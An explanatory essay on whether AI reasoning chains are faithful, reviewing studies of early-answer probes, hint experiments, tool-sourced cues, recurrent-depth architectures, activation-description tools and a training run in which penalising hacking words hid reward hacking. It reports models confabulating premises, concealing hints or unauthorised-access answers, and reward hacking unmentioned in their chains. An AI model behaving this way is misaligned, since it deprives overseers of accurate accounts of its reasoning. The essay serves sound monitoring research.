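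In one chain, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall what "New World Order" meant, then went through all four options three times, although the probe had predicted the answer with over 90% confidence since the first step. In another chain, about the output of a line of Python code, the probe predicted the answer that was right for Python 2 until step 38, when the model wrote that the question concerned Python 3.

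Boppana and colleagues also counted the places where a model reconsiders, backtracks or has a sudden realisation. In DeepSeek-R1's chains on the general questions, these appeared at a rate of 0.020 per step when the probe was confident throughout and 0.045 when it was not. They take this as a sign that such moments are genuine. The difference is encouraging, but a reader who sees "wait" in a chain still can't be sure that the model was in doubt. The researchers also found no consistent link between the timing of these moments and shifts in the probe's confidence.

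Two other studies tried to read the answer before the chain began. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested five small non-reasoning models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families on four sets of yes-or-no questions. The study applied a probe at the colon after "Let's think step by step" and measured how often it ranked a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On questions about anachronisms, every model's probe scored at least 0.98. On logical deduction, where chains generally helped most, scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.88.

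Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied a model's decision whether to call a software tool, such as a weather service, to meet a user's request. They tested two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two benchmarks. Before the model had written a word, their probes scored above 0.90 by the same kind of measure in all four combinations of model and benchmark. The early prediction matched the probe's prediction at the end of the chain more than 80% of the time.

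Both teams then pushed the activations in the direction the probes associated with the opposite outcome. Cox and colleagues could reverse more than half of the answers this way. Pushing in unrelated directions reversed fewer answers, but still a noticeable number. Esakkiraja and colleagues, pushing at full strength, reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, benchmark and direction, while a push taken from an unrelated task reversed none.

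A user asked Qwen3-4B to "play baby Shark" when its only tool set the volume. Normally, the model responded that it couldn't play music. When the researchers pushed it towards using a tool, it wrote in its chain that the tool only changed the volume, then set the volume to 100 anyway. On one benchmark, two other models judged the cases where Qwen3-4B switched to using a tool. They agreed on how to classify 58 cases, and in 53 of them the chain justified the call with invented facts or intentions.

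Cox and colleagues found a similar pattern, which they call *confabulation*, in which the model states false premises that support the answer it is being pushed towards. In other chains, the premises were true but the answer did not follow from them. Confabulation connects the two kinds of transparency. A reader of a confabulated chain sees a conclusion that follows from its premises, but the model wrote those premises because of the conclusion.

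### Is a chain with an early answer a rationalisation?

Even if researchers can predict a model's answer in advance, there are several reasons to be cautious about concluding that the answer was already fixed and that the chain is a rationalisation.

A probe can predict an answer that the model has not yet reached. The prompt often makes it obvious whether a suitable tool is available, so a person who had read only the prompt could also predict many of the decisions to call one. A probe might do the same using the information about the prompt in the activations. Pushing the activations gives better evidence that the model uses the information, but both teams kept pushing while the model wrote, so their results don't isolate the effect of a decision made before the first word. Cox and colleagues also report that pushing had little effect on the answers of a reasoning model they tried.

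Even a real early answer may be only a first guess. A doctor may suspect appendicitis on seeing a patient and then order a scan. The scan is not a rationalisation if the doctor would have changed the diagnosis had it come out differently. Let a₀ be the early answer and a the final one. A high value of P(a = a₀) could mean that the chain does nothing, or that it is a serious check on guesses that are usually right. To tell these apart, one needs

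P(a ≠ a₀ | the steps in the chain count against a₀)

If this probability is high, the model is using its chain to check the answer, as DeepSeek-R1 seems to have done with the Python question. If it is close to zero, the chain makes no difference to the answer. Overall agreement of 80% or more, as in the study of tool calls, does little to distinguish these cases, because most chains may have contained nothing that counted against the first guess.

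The early answer could also have come from the same considerations that the chain later presents, as in the second causal picture. The chain would then be a report of the model's reasons, though written too late to produce the answer. A chain is a rationalisation only if its reasons differ from the ones that led the model to the answer, and timing alone can't show that they do. Even so, the repeated review of the options for "New World Order" is misleading, because it suggests that the model was undecided when the activations indicate that it was not.

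### Invalid steps and right answers

A chain can also affect an answer even when its steps don't make sense. Quanta Magazine describes 2025 experiments in Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University. When the researchers replaced a model's correct chains with incorrect or irrelevant ones, its performance on a formal reasoning task did not get worse. A model they trained only on correct chains sometimes wrote invalid ones and still solved the problem.

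Kambhampati compares the written chain to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory. On this hypothesis, a model finds its answer by a process between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. The words would help by making the right answer easier to retrieve, so the answer would depend on the chain but not on its meaning. This would be a problem for transparency of inference, because readers would be following steps that the model did not follow.

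The hypothesis explains why irrelevant text can sometimes work as well as a proper chain. It fits less well with the Huhulians example, where the model took the false 20% and correctly multiplied it by 30%, or with the additions in which GPT-OSS-20B produced the subtotal that an altered number required. In those cases, the next line depended on what the previous one stated. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that some earlier critical results, from Apple, reflected a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. Other researchers there agreed that findings from small open models may not carry over to the newest ones.

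Quanta Magazine also reports on a 2025 paper from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, which found that 30% to 60% of the steps in the chains of leading open models had "minimal causal impact" on answers to mathematics questions. Some of those steps could still matter as backups for others. But removing half of the steps together barely reduced accuracy, so much of the text must have been unnecessary, and a reader cannot easily tell which parts.

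### How much a model can do without text

A model needs its chain only for what it cannot compute before writing the next token. In an ordinary network, the activations for a token pass once through a fixed stack of layers, and a result from the top layer can return to the bottom only through a token the model writes. nostalgebraist therefore describes the chain as a bottleneck. Any calculation with more consecutive steps than the layers can carry out must pass through the text, perhaps in a form that people can't decipher. This is the best general reason to expect chains to matter on hard problems, but it weakens as models become able to carry out more steps internally.

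*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) reports OpenAI research on how well models reason without a chain and how well they can control what they write in one. Models that were better at predicting text before further training, which is measured as lower *perplexity*, reasoned better without a chain. Some changes to the architecture also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over the chain. The OpenAI team regards both abilities as imperfect indicators of monitorability, but expects chains to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent. Keeping an old architecture wouldn't be enough to prevent this, because developers want lower perplexity anyway.

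One architectural change became a public dispute in September 2026, after The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* (2026) drew attention to the design of a forthcoming OpenAI model. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, explains the technique, called *recurrent depth*. The network passes its activations through the same block of layers several times before it writes anything. If a network has L layers and runs a block of k of them r times, each token passes through

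L + (r − 1) · k

layers in all. With invented numbers, a network of 60 layers that runs 20 of them four times does 120 layers' worth of consecutive computation per token, and the extra 60 leave no text behind.

Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, points out that looping a model's layers does not suppress the written chain, although Kahn describes the final answer as the only readable output of such a model. Reusing layers adds hidden computation before each token, as ordinary layers do, so the model may need to write fewer steps. Raschka adds that making a model larger would have the same effect.

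OpenAI disputed that Astra's reasoning had become less transparent and told critics it had limited the looping to keep the chain legible. Several of the safety experts Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that monitoring might become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, Astra can do much more without a chain than Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and has more control over the chain it writes. These comparisons don't show how much of the difference comes from looping, because Astra is also more capable.

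Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* builds on work at Google DeepMind to propose a measure for comparing architectures on this point. It estimates how much consecutive computation an architecture lets a model do without putting any of it into words, though the model might use only part of that capacity. A model with greater opaque depth could still write accurate chains, as in the second causal picture. But on problems it can solve internally, the bottleneck would no longer force its reasoning into the text, and a reader would need another reason to think the chain describes that reasoning.

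## Testing what put the premises into the chain

A model can rely on every step of its chain and still have written those steps for a reason the chain does not mention. Researchers usually look for such reasons by adding to the prompt a *hint* that points to a particular answer.

### Planting a hint

The experiment has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
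2. Ask again with a hint towards a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours C.
3. Keep only the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Read the chain in each of those cases and check whether it mentions the hint as a reason.

The score is the share of the remaining cases in which the chain mentions the hint. Step 3 excludes cases where the hint didn't change the answer, since there is no reason for a chain to mention a hint that made no difference. The filter is imperfect because a model sometimes changes its answer by chance when asked the same question again.

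Miles Turpin and others ran an early version of this test in 2023. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team reordered the multiple-choice options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same place, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that place, but their chains never mentioned the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks, and the models wrote detailed chains in support of their wrong answers.

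In 2025 Yanda Chen and others at Anthropic tested two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, by adding hints to questions. Some hints cited a professor, and others put the answer in apparent metadata for the question. In a more worrying kind, the model read that it had gained unauthorised access to the system, and was given the answer and left to decide whether to use it. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek-R1 39%. For the group of hints that included unauthorised access, Claude did so 41% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 19%.

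Chains that didn't mention the hint were substantially longer on average than those that did, so the models were not leaving it out to save space. Anthropic gives the example of a question about which of four things increases cancer risk: red meat, dietary fat, fish or obesity. A hint points to fish, and the model writes a long explanation of why fish is the answer. Someone who checks only whether the conclusion follows from the statements about fish may find no fault, even though the hint is the reason the chain is about fish.

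Chen's team expected training on harder tasks to make the chains more faithful, because the model would learn to rely on them more. They trained an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult maths and coding problems. Its faithfulness scores on two sets of questions rose by 63% and 41% in relative terms, but levelled off at 28% and 20%. In another experiment, they rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to do this more than 99% of the time, but in most test scenarios they admitted it in fewer than 2% of their chains.

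A hint that gives the answer takes no reasoning to use, and Anthropic acknowledges that its questions were not hard enough to require a chain. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies from 2025 in which chains tended to be faithful when the model needed them for the task. A model might have to write out a hint that took several steps to decode. The low scores are therefore evidence mainly about influences that a model can use without writing anything down, but these include a surname on a CV.

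### Newer models

Many recent commercial models show only a summary of their reasoning, so much of the best new evidence comes from models whose weights anyone can download. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 of these models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged it at a rate that ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. The models least often acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer (35.5%) and hints that gave the user's opinion (53.9%).

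These scores depend on how the chains are classified, so they do not establish that models have become more open since Chen's experiment. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that gave the user's opinion, two of the methods agreed hardly more often than expected by chance.

Young searched for keywords and found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in what they tell the user. A more innocent explanation may be that final answers normally address the question and leave out most of the reasoning. A keyword search also counts reasoning that mentions the professor only to disagree. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer will usually not learn about the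 hint.

Models may also acknowledge harmful hints more often than helpful ones. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time, but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Perhaps a helpful hint leads the model to an argument that works without the hint, so the model has no need to mention it. If so, models are least likely to reveal where their premises came from when the premises are true, and a reader who checked them would find nothing suspicious.

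### Cues that arrive through a tool

A model that works as an agent reads emails, notes and web pages through tools, and any of these can influence it. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) compared cues in tool results with cues in the user's message. They tested 15 downloadable models, including the 1.6-trillion-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro. In one scenario, about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, the cue revealed the user's political leaning. It appeared in either the message or a tool result, as a plain summary or as raw material such as Slack messages. Each cue had the same wording in both places.

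In this experiment, a chain that only mentioned the user's politics did not count as open. It had to state the decision to tailor the answer to them. If a fraction f of the answers match the user's preference, and a fraction v of the chains behind those answers state the decision, then the rate of silent adoption is

f · (1 − v)

All 15 models stated the decision more often when the cue was in the user's message than when it came from a tool. The difference in v ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Silent adoption was 3 to 21 points higher for cues from tools. All the models also stated the decision less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material.

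Some of these answers may have matched the user's preference by coincidence, in which case the chain left out nothing that influenced the answer. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by dropping cases in which the same model took a firm position without any cue. But if models make less use of what tools return, more of the matches there would be coincidences, which would explain part of the gap without any concealment.

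Asking models to reveal their sources did not reliably help. Gema and colleagues instructed models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and say how it shaped the answer. The gap in silent adoption between cues from tools and cues in the user's message narrowed for seven models and widened for four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models silently adopted cues in the user's message more often.

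The chains did little to help an automated monitor either. GPT-5.6-Luna read transcripts from eight of the models and rated how far each answer had been tailored to a preference. It scored between 0.71 and 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Seeing the chain as well as the prompt and the answer improved its score by only 0.01 to 0.02 when the cue was in the user's message, and made no detectable difference when the cue came from a tool.

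### When two kinds of test disagree

Zaman and Srivastava compared the hint experiment with two tests of whether the answer depends on the chain. One test replaces the chain with dots, and the other makes the model unlearn a step. They used three small models from the Llama and Gemma families and three sets of questions. Each hint was a professor's opinion, an answer in the metadata, or black squares marking the correct options in the examples and the suggested option in the question. In every combination, at least 80% of the chains that accompanied a switched answer did not mention the hint.

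Many of these chains passed one of the other tests. Replacing the chain with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many of the combinations, and in 60% for the smallest Llama model with black squares. By the unlearning test, that model relied on at least one step in at least half of its chains. This test works only when the model gives the same answer with and without its chain. More of the Gemma model's chains passed the dots test, but fewer passed the unlearning test. For two larger models, Llama 3.3 70B and the reasoning model Qwen3-32B, up to 72% of the chains that failed the hint test passed the dots test.

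Zaman and Srivastava conclude that no single measure captures faithfulness. Much of the disagreement among measures arises because they test two different demands on a chain. The dots and unlearning tests check whether the model used what it wrote, which is part of transparency of inference. A hint experiment checks whether the text reveals something that influenced it, which is part of transparency of origin. The hiring chain would fail a test of whether it mentions the surname but pass a test of whether the recommendation depends on the three years, and both results would be correct.

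### Sampling many chains

A chain might omit a hint because it can include only so much, in which case another attempt might mention it. To test this idea, Zaman and Srivastava sampled 128 chains for each question and defined *faithful@k* as the probability that at least one of k chains mentions the hint. If n of the sampled chains led to the hinted answer and m of those mention the hint, then

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

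where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For example, if 4 chains out of 40 mention the hint, faithful@1 is 0.10 and faithful@16 is 0.88.

When the hint was the professor's opinion, the Gemma model reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16, while the two small Llama models stayed below 0.5. When the hint was metadata or black squares, further attempts made little difference to any of the three models. Qwen3-32B improved with further attempts on all three kinds of hint.

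Zaman and Srivastava argue that the steady rise fits incomplete reporting better than occasional luck. But faithful@k cannot fall as k grows, and it rises even if mentions are pure luck. A model that mentioned the hint at random in 13% of its chains would have a faithful@16 of

1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89

They also point out that the curves differ sharply between hints, which they would not expect from luck. But a model that mentioned a hint once in a thousand chains would reach only 0.016 at k = 16, so its curve would look flat. Different rates of mentioning each hint could therefore produce the whole pattern.

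Errors in detecting mentions add to the doubt. Zaman and Srivastava used another model to detect them. It agreed with their own labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. If these figures all come from one sample, the model reported a mention in about one in ten chains that had none. At that rate, 16 attempts would usually include at least one false report. The flat curves suggest it made fewer such errors with metadata and black squares. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the dots and unlearning tests on only the chains that contained no words from the hint, and their findings held, but this check does not cover faithful@k.

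Sampling many chains could help a developer even if the measure does little to explain why a chain omits a hint. If one chain in forty includes "the professor suggested C", the developer has reason to suspect that the suggestion also influenced the other thirty-nine.

### How much of a hint's effect runs through the chain

A hint can lead the model to write different premises, which then lead to a different answer. It can also affect the answer directly, whatever the chain contains. *Causal mediation analysis* separates these two routes by pairing each prompt with a chain written for the other one. Let x be the prompt without the hint and x_h the prompt with it, let c and c_h be the chains that the model writes for each, and let a_h be the hinted answer. Then

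total effect = p(a_h | x_h, c_h) − p(a_h | x, c)

direct effect = p(a_h | x_h, c) − p(a_h | x, c)

indirect effect = p(a_h | x, c_h) − p(a_h | x, c)

Adding the hint to the prompt while keeping the old chain measures the direct effect. Using the new chain without the hint in the prompt measures the indirect effect.

Suppose a small model usually says that apples float, and a user adds "my daughter says apples sink". With this remark in the prompt, the model writes a chain that gives an apple's density as 1.1 and does not mention the daughter. These are invented probabilities that it answers "sink":

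| | Ordinary chain | Chain written after the remark |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without the remark | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Prompt with the remark | 0.25 | 0.70 |

The remark's total effect is 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60. Of this, 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15 is direct and 0.55 − 0.10 = 0.45, or three-quarters, runs through the chain. A reader who concludes that the model said "sink" largely because of the 1.1 would be right, but could not tell from the chain that the 1.1 is there because of the daughter.

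The two parts add up to the total here because the remark raises the probability by 0.15 with either chain. If the bottom right figure were 0.90, the total effect would be 0.80, and the remaining 0.20 would come from the remark and the new chain acting together. For instance, the remark might make the model more likely to accept a density of 1.1.

Zaman and Srivastava applied this analysis to chains that did not mention the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The direct effect was larger than the indirect effect for the Gemma model on two sets, and the indirect effect was larger for the bigger Llama model on two. The direct effect mostly dominated when the hint was metadata, and the indirect effect when it was black squares. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that metadata gives the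 answer away, so the chain can only justify it, whereas the squares are subtler and give the chain a larger role in producing the answer.

For Qwen3-32B, by contrast, the indirect effect of the metadata hint was negative, which means that the chain it wrote after seeing the hint made the hinted answer less probable. If the model chose that answer anyway, something other than the chain must have led it there.

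Zaman and Srivastava take the indirect effects as evidence that the chains are not purely post-hoc rationalisations. The model does use the chains, but it may still have written them to support an answer it already had. It could settle on "sink" because of the remark, pick 1.1 to fit, and then read 1.1 and answer "sink", which would produce a large indirect effect. The model could also copy the answer if the chain ends by naming it, which would inflate the effect. Deleting lines that name the answer before swapping the chains, as Pal and colleagues did when they passed chains between models, would reduce this problem.

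Zaman and Srivastava used the *logit lens*, which turns activations from the middle of the network into candidate words. In chains that never mentioned the professor, words related to the hint were sometimes among the top five candidates. They tended to appear near the word "answer", at turns such as "however", and at the start of numbered steps. Their appearance at the start of steps would make sense if the hint helped to shape each step as the model began it, but the logit lens shows only that the information was present.

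### Varying the factors that a chain cites

Hint experiments begin with a known influence and look for it in the text. A tester can also begin with the text, take a factor that it treats as decisive, and change that factor in the prompt. The hiring chain treats the applicant's years of experience as decisive. To check this, the tester could change the CV so that she spent six years at the hospital instead of three, and have the model write a new chain. The tester could then restore the original CV and change something that the chain does not mention, such as her address or surname. Each factor has four possible results:

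| | Changing it changes the answer | Changing it makes no difference |
|---|---|---|
| The chain cites it | The claim is supported | The claim is doubtful |
| The chain does not cite it | The chain omits an influence | The omission is harmless |

Hint experiments test only for influences that a chain omits. Varying the factors a chain cites can also expose stated reasons that made no difference to the answer. An unchanged answer doesn't prove that a cited factor played no role, because it may be one of several factors that were each enough to produce that answer.

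The tester edits the CV to find out whether line 2 of the chain depends on it. Editing line 2 itself would show only whether the recommendation depends on that line. If the tester changes the CV to give six years at the hospital and the new chain still has "three", the model did not get that figure from the CV.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a general way to score such comparisons. The tester specifies how the prompts are related and how the outputs should therefore be related. For example, two applications that differ only in the surname should get the same recommendation. A model scores 0 if its outputs comply and −1 if they do not. The method also works for a model's descriptions of itself. When a model writes that it would interview this applicant if they had five years of experience, the tester can give it a CV with that change and check whether it recommends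 an interview.

Pres and colleagues want developers to train models on scores like these. A model could improve its score by describing its behaviour more accurately or by changing its behaviour to fit the description. In the hiring case, that would mean either reporting the surname's effect or ending it. They also cite 2026 experiments in which training for consistency made some specially built models more sycophantic, so a developer would still have to check what the model had become consistent about.

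The main difficulty is choosing what to vary. Some factors matter only in combination, and 20 factors with two values each give over a million possible prompts. A tester has to guess which few are worth trying, and most people who read the hiring chain would not guess that the surname affects how the model counts years.

### Tracing a premise inside the model

Barez and colleagues think that some shortcuts can be detected only by looking inside a model, because the chains that hide them read coherently. Lindsey and colleagues looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku by first training a replacement model that imitates it but has components that people can interpret more easily. For a given prompt, they drew an *attribution graph*, which maps which components contributed to which others and to the output. The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and they tested it by changing a component's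 activity in the original and checking whether the output changed as predicted, as it did when they replaced Texas with California.

This method can identify where a premise came from. In one case, it showed that the model had worked backwards from the user's suggested answer of 4 to a cosine of 0.8. A tester could look for similar evidence from outside the model by suggesting 3 instead. If the model then gave the cosine as 0.6, it would almost certainly be working backwards.

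A model can give a false account of its own method even when the prompt contains no misleading hint. When the model added 36 and 59, one path through the network estimated the rough size of the sum and another worked out its last digit, but the model then described the school method of carrying digits. It had presumably learned that description from texts in which people explain addition, while the method it used developed separately in training. The description came after the answer, so it was not a misleading reasoning chain.

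Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, regard this kind of intervention as the best available standard because the test is separate from the explanation and could have refuted it. But they note that the components belong to the replacement model, which may work differently from the original even when their outputs match, and that each graph takes a great deal of human effort. Tracing every premise in a long chain, which may contain dozens, would be impractical.

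A tester who already suspects a particular influence may not need a full graph. Zaman and Srivastava mention 2025 work by Karvonen and Marks, who reduced racial and gender bias by intervening on a model's internal representations. In the hiring case, a tester could look for the pattern of activations that represents what the surname suggests about the applicant, remove it, and see whether line 2 changes from three years to six.

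### Turning activations into sentences

A program that could describe activations in English would make it much easier to find the origin of a premise. In 2026, Anthropic researchers led by Fraser-Taliente built one called a *natural language autoencoder*. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the *verbaliser*, takes in an activation in place of a word and writes a short description of it. The second, the *reconstructor*, estimates the activation from that description alone. Training reduces the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² between the original activation h, which is a long list of numbers, and the reconstruction ĥ. For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured about 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

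The descriptions suggested that early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 were treating an English-speaking user as Russian, although nothing in the prompt indicated this. When the researchers looked for the origin, they found faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the replies.

Šekrst and Geld object that a good reconstruction does not show that the description is true. The reconstructor only needs enough information to identify the activation, and a description can provide that while being wrong about what the activation does. In their example, a description mentions words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The words alone may be enough for the reconstruction, in which case the score would be just as good if the claim about a decision were false. In the hiring case, a description might correctly report that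 the activations represent the applicant's surname but give a made-up reason why the surname matters to the model.

The developers' own results support this objection. They deleted individual claims about the prompt from the descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstructions became. Deleting true claims had a larger effect than deleting false ones, but deleting false claims close to the topic had a larger effect than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld infer that the score rewards closeness to the topic and not truth as such. They add that the rate of invented details stayed flat during training, but should have fallen if the score strongly favoured true claims.

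One experiment also provides evidence that the descriptions pick out something real. The model was about to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept this result, but note that the evidence comes from the intervention, not the quality of the reconstruction.

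The developers advise people to read the descriptions for recurring themes and to check any hypothesis by other means. Šekrst and Geld reply that such checks are hardest where they matter most. For example, nobody has an independent record of whether a model believes that someone is testing it. Claims about premises are often easier to check. If a description suggests that the 0.8 came from the user's remark, a tester can delete the remark and rerun the model. The descriptions could therefore help testers choose what to vary, but perhaps not often, because the similar tool that Karvonen and colleagues tried almost never mentioned the link between a feature of the prompt and the behaviour it caused.

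### Penalising what a chain admits

Chains often leave out influences, so a developer might hope to train those influences away by penalising chains that show signs of them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally did something similar. A penalty for *reward hacking*, which means earning reward through shortcuts that defeat the purpose of a task, also applied to the model's written reasoning.

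A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up the shortcut or by no longer writing about it. Giving up the shortcut may reduce its reward on the task, but not writing about it doesn't, as long as the model can take the shortcut without the words. Training should therefore favour leaving the shortcut unmentioned. Figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), fit this expectation. Over the run, the frequency of words associated with hacking fell by 61%, but features of the solutions associated with hacking increased by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

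If the number of hacks grew in line with those features, there were 126 hacks by the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model did not mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, and the number it did mention would have fallen from about 89 to 80. Someone monitoring the run by searching the chains for words about hacking would have thought the problem was shrinking.

In a comparable run where the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty probably caused the change. The evidence for both the size of the effect and its cause comes from very few runs, and the run with the penalty was small and not part of training any production model. Google cites the episode to illustrate why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

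Developers can also train models to disclose more. Zaman and Srivastava describe verbalization finetuning, a 2025 method that encourages models to state when they are exploiting a flaw in how they earn reward. They think it is unclear how widely models would do this, because the tests closely resembled the training. A model might learn to mention cues planted by experimenters, such as professors and metadata, but still not mention the surname on a CV.
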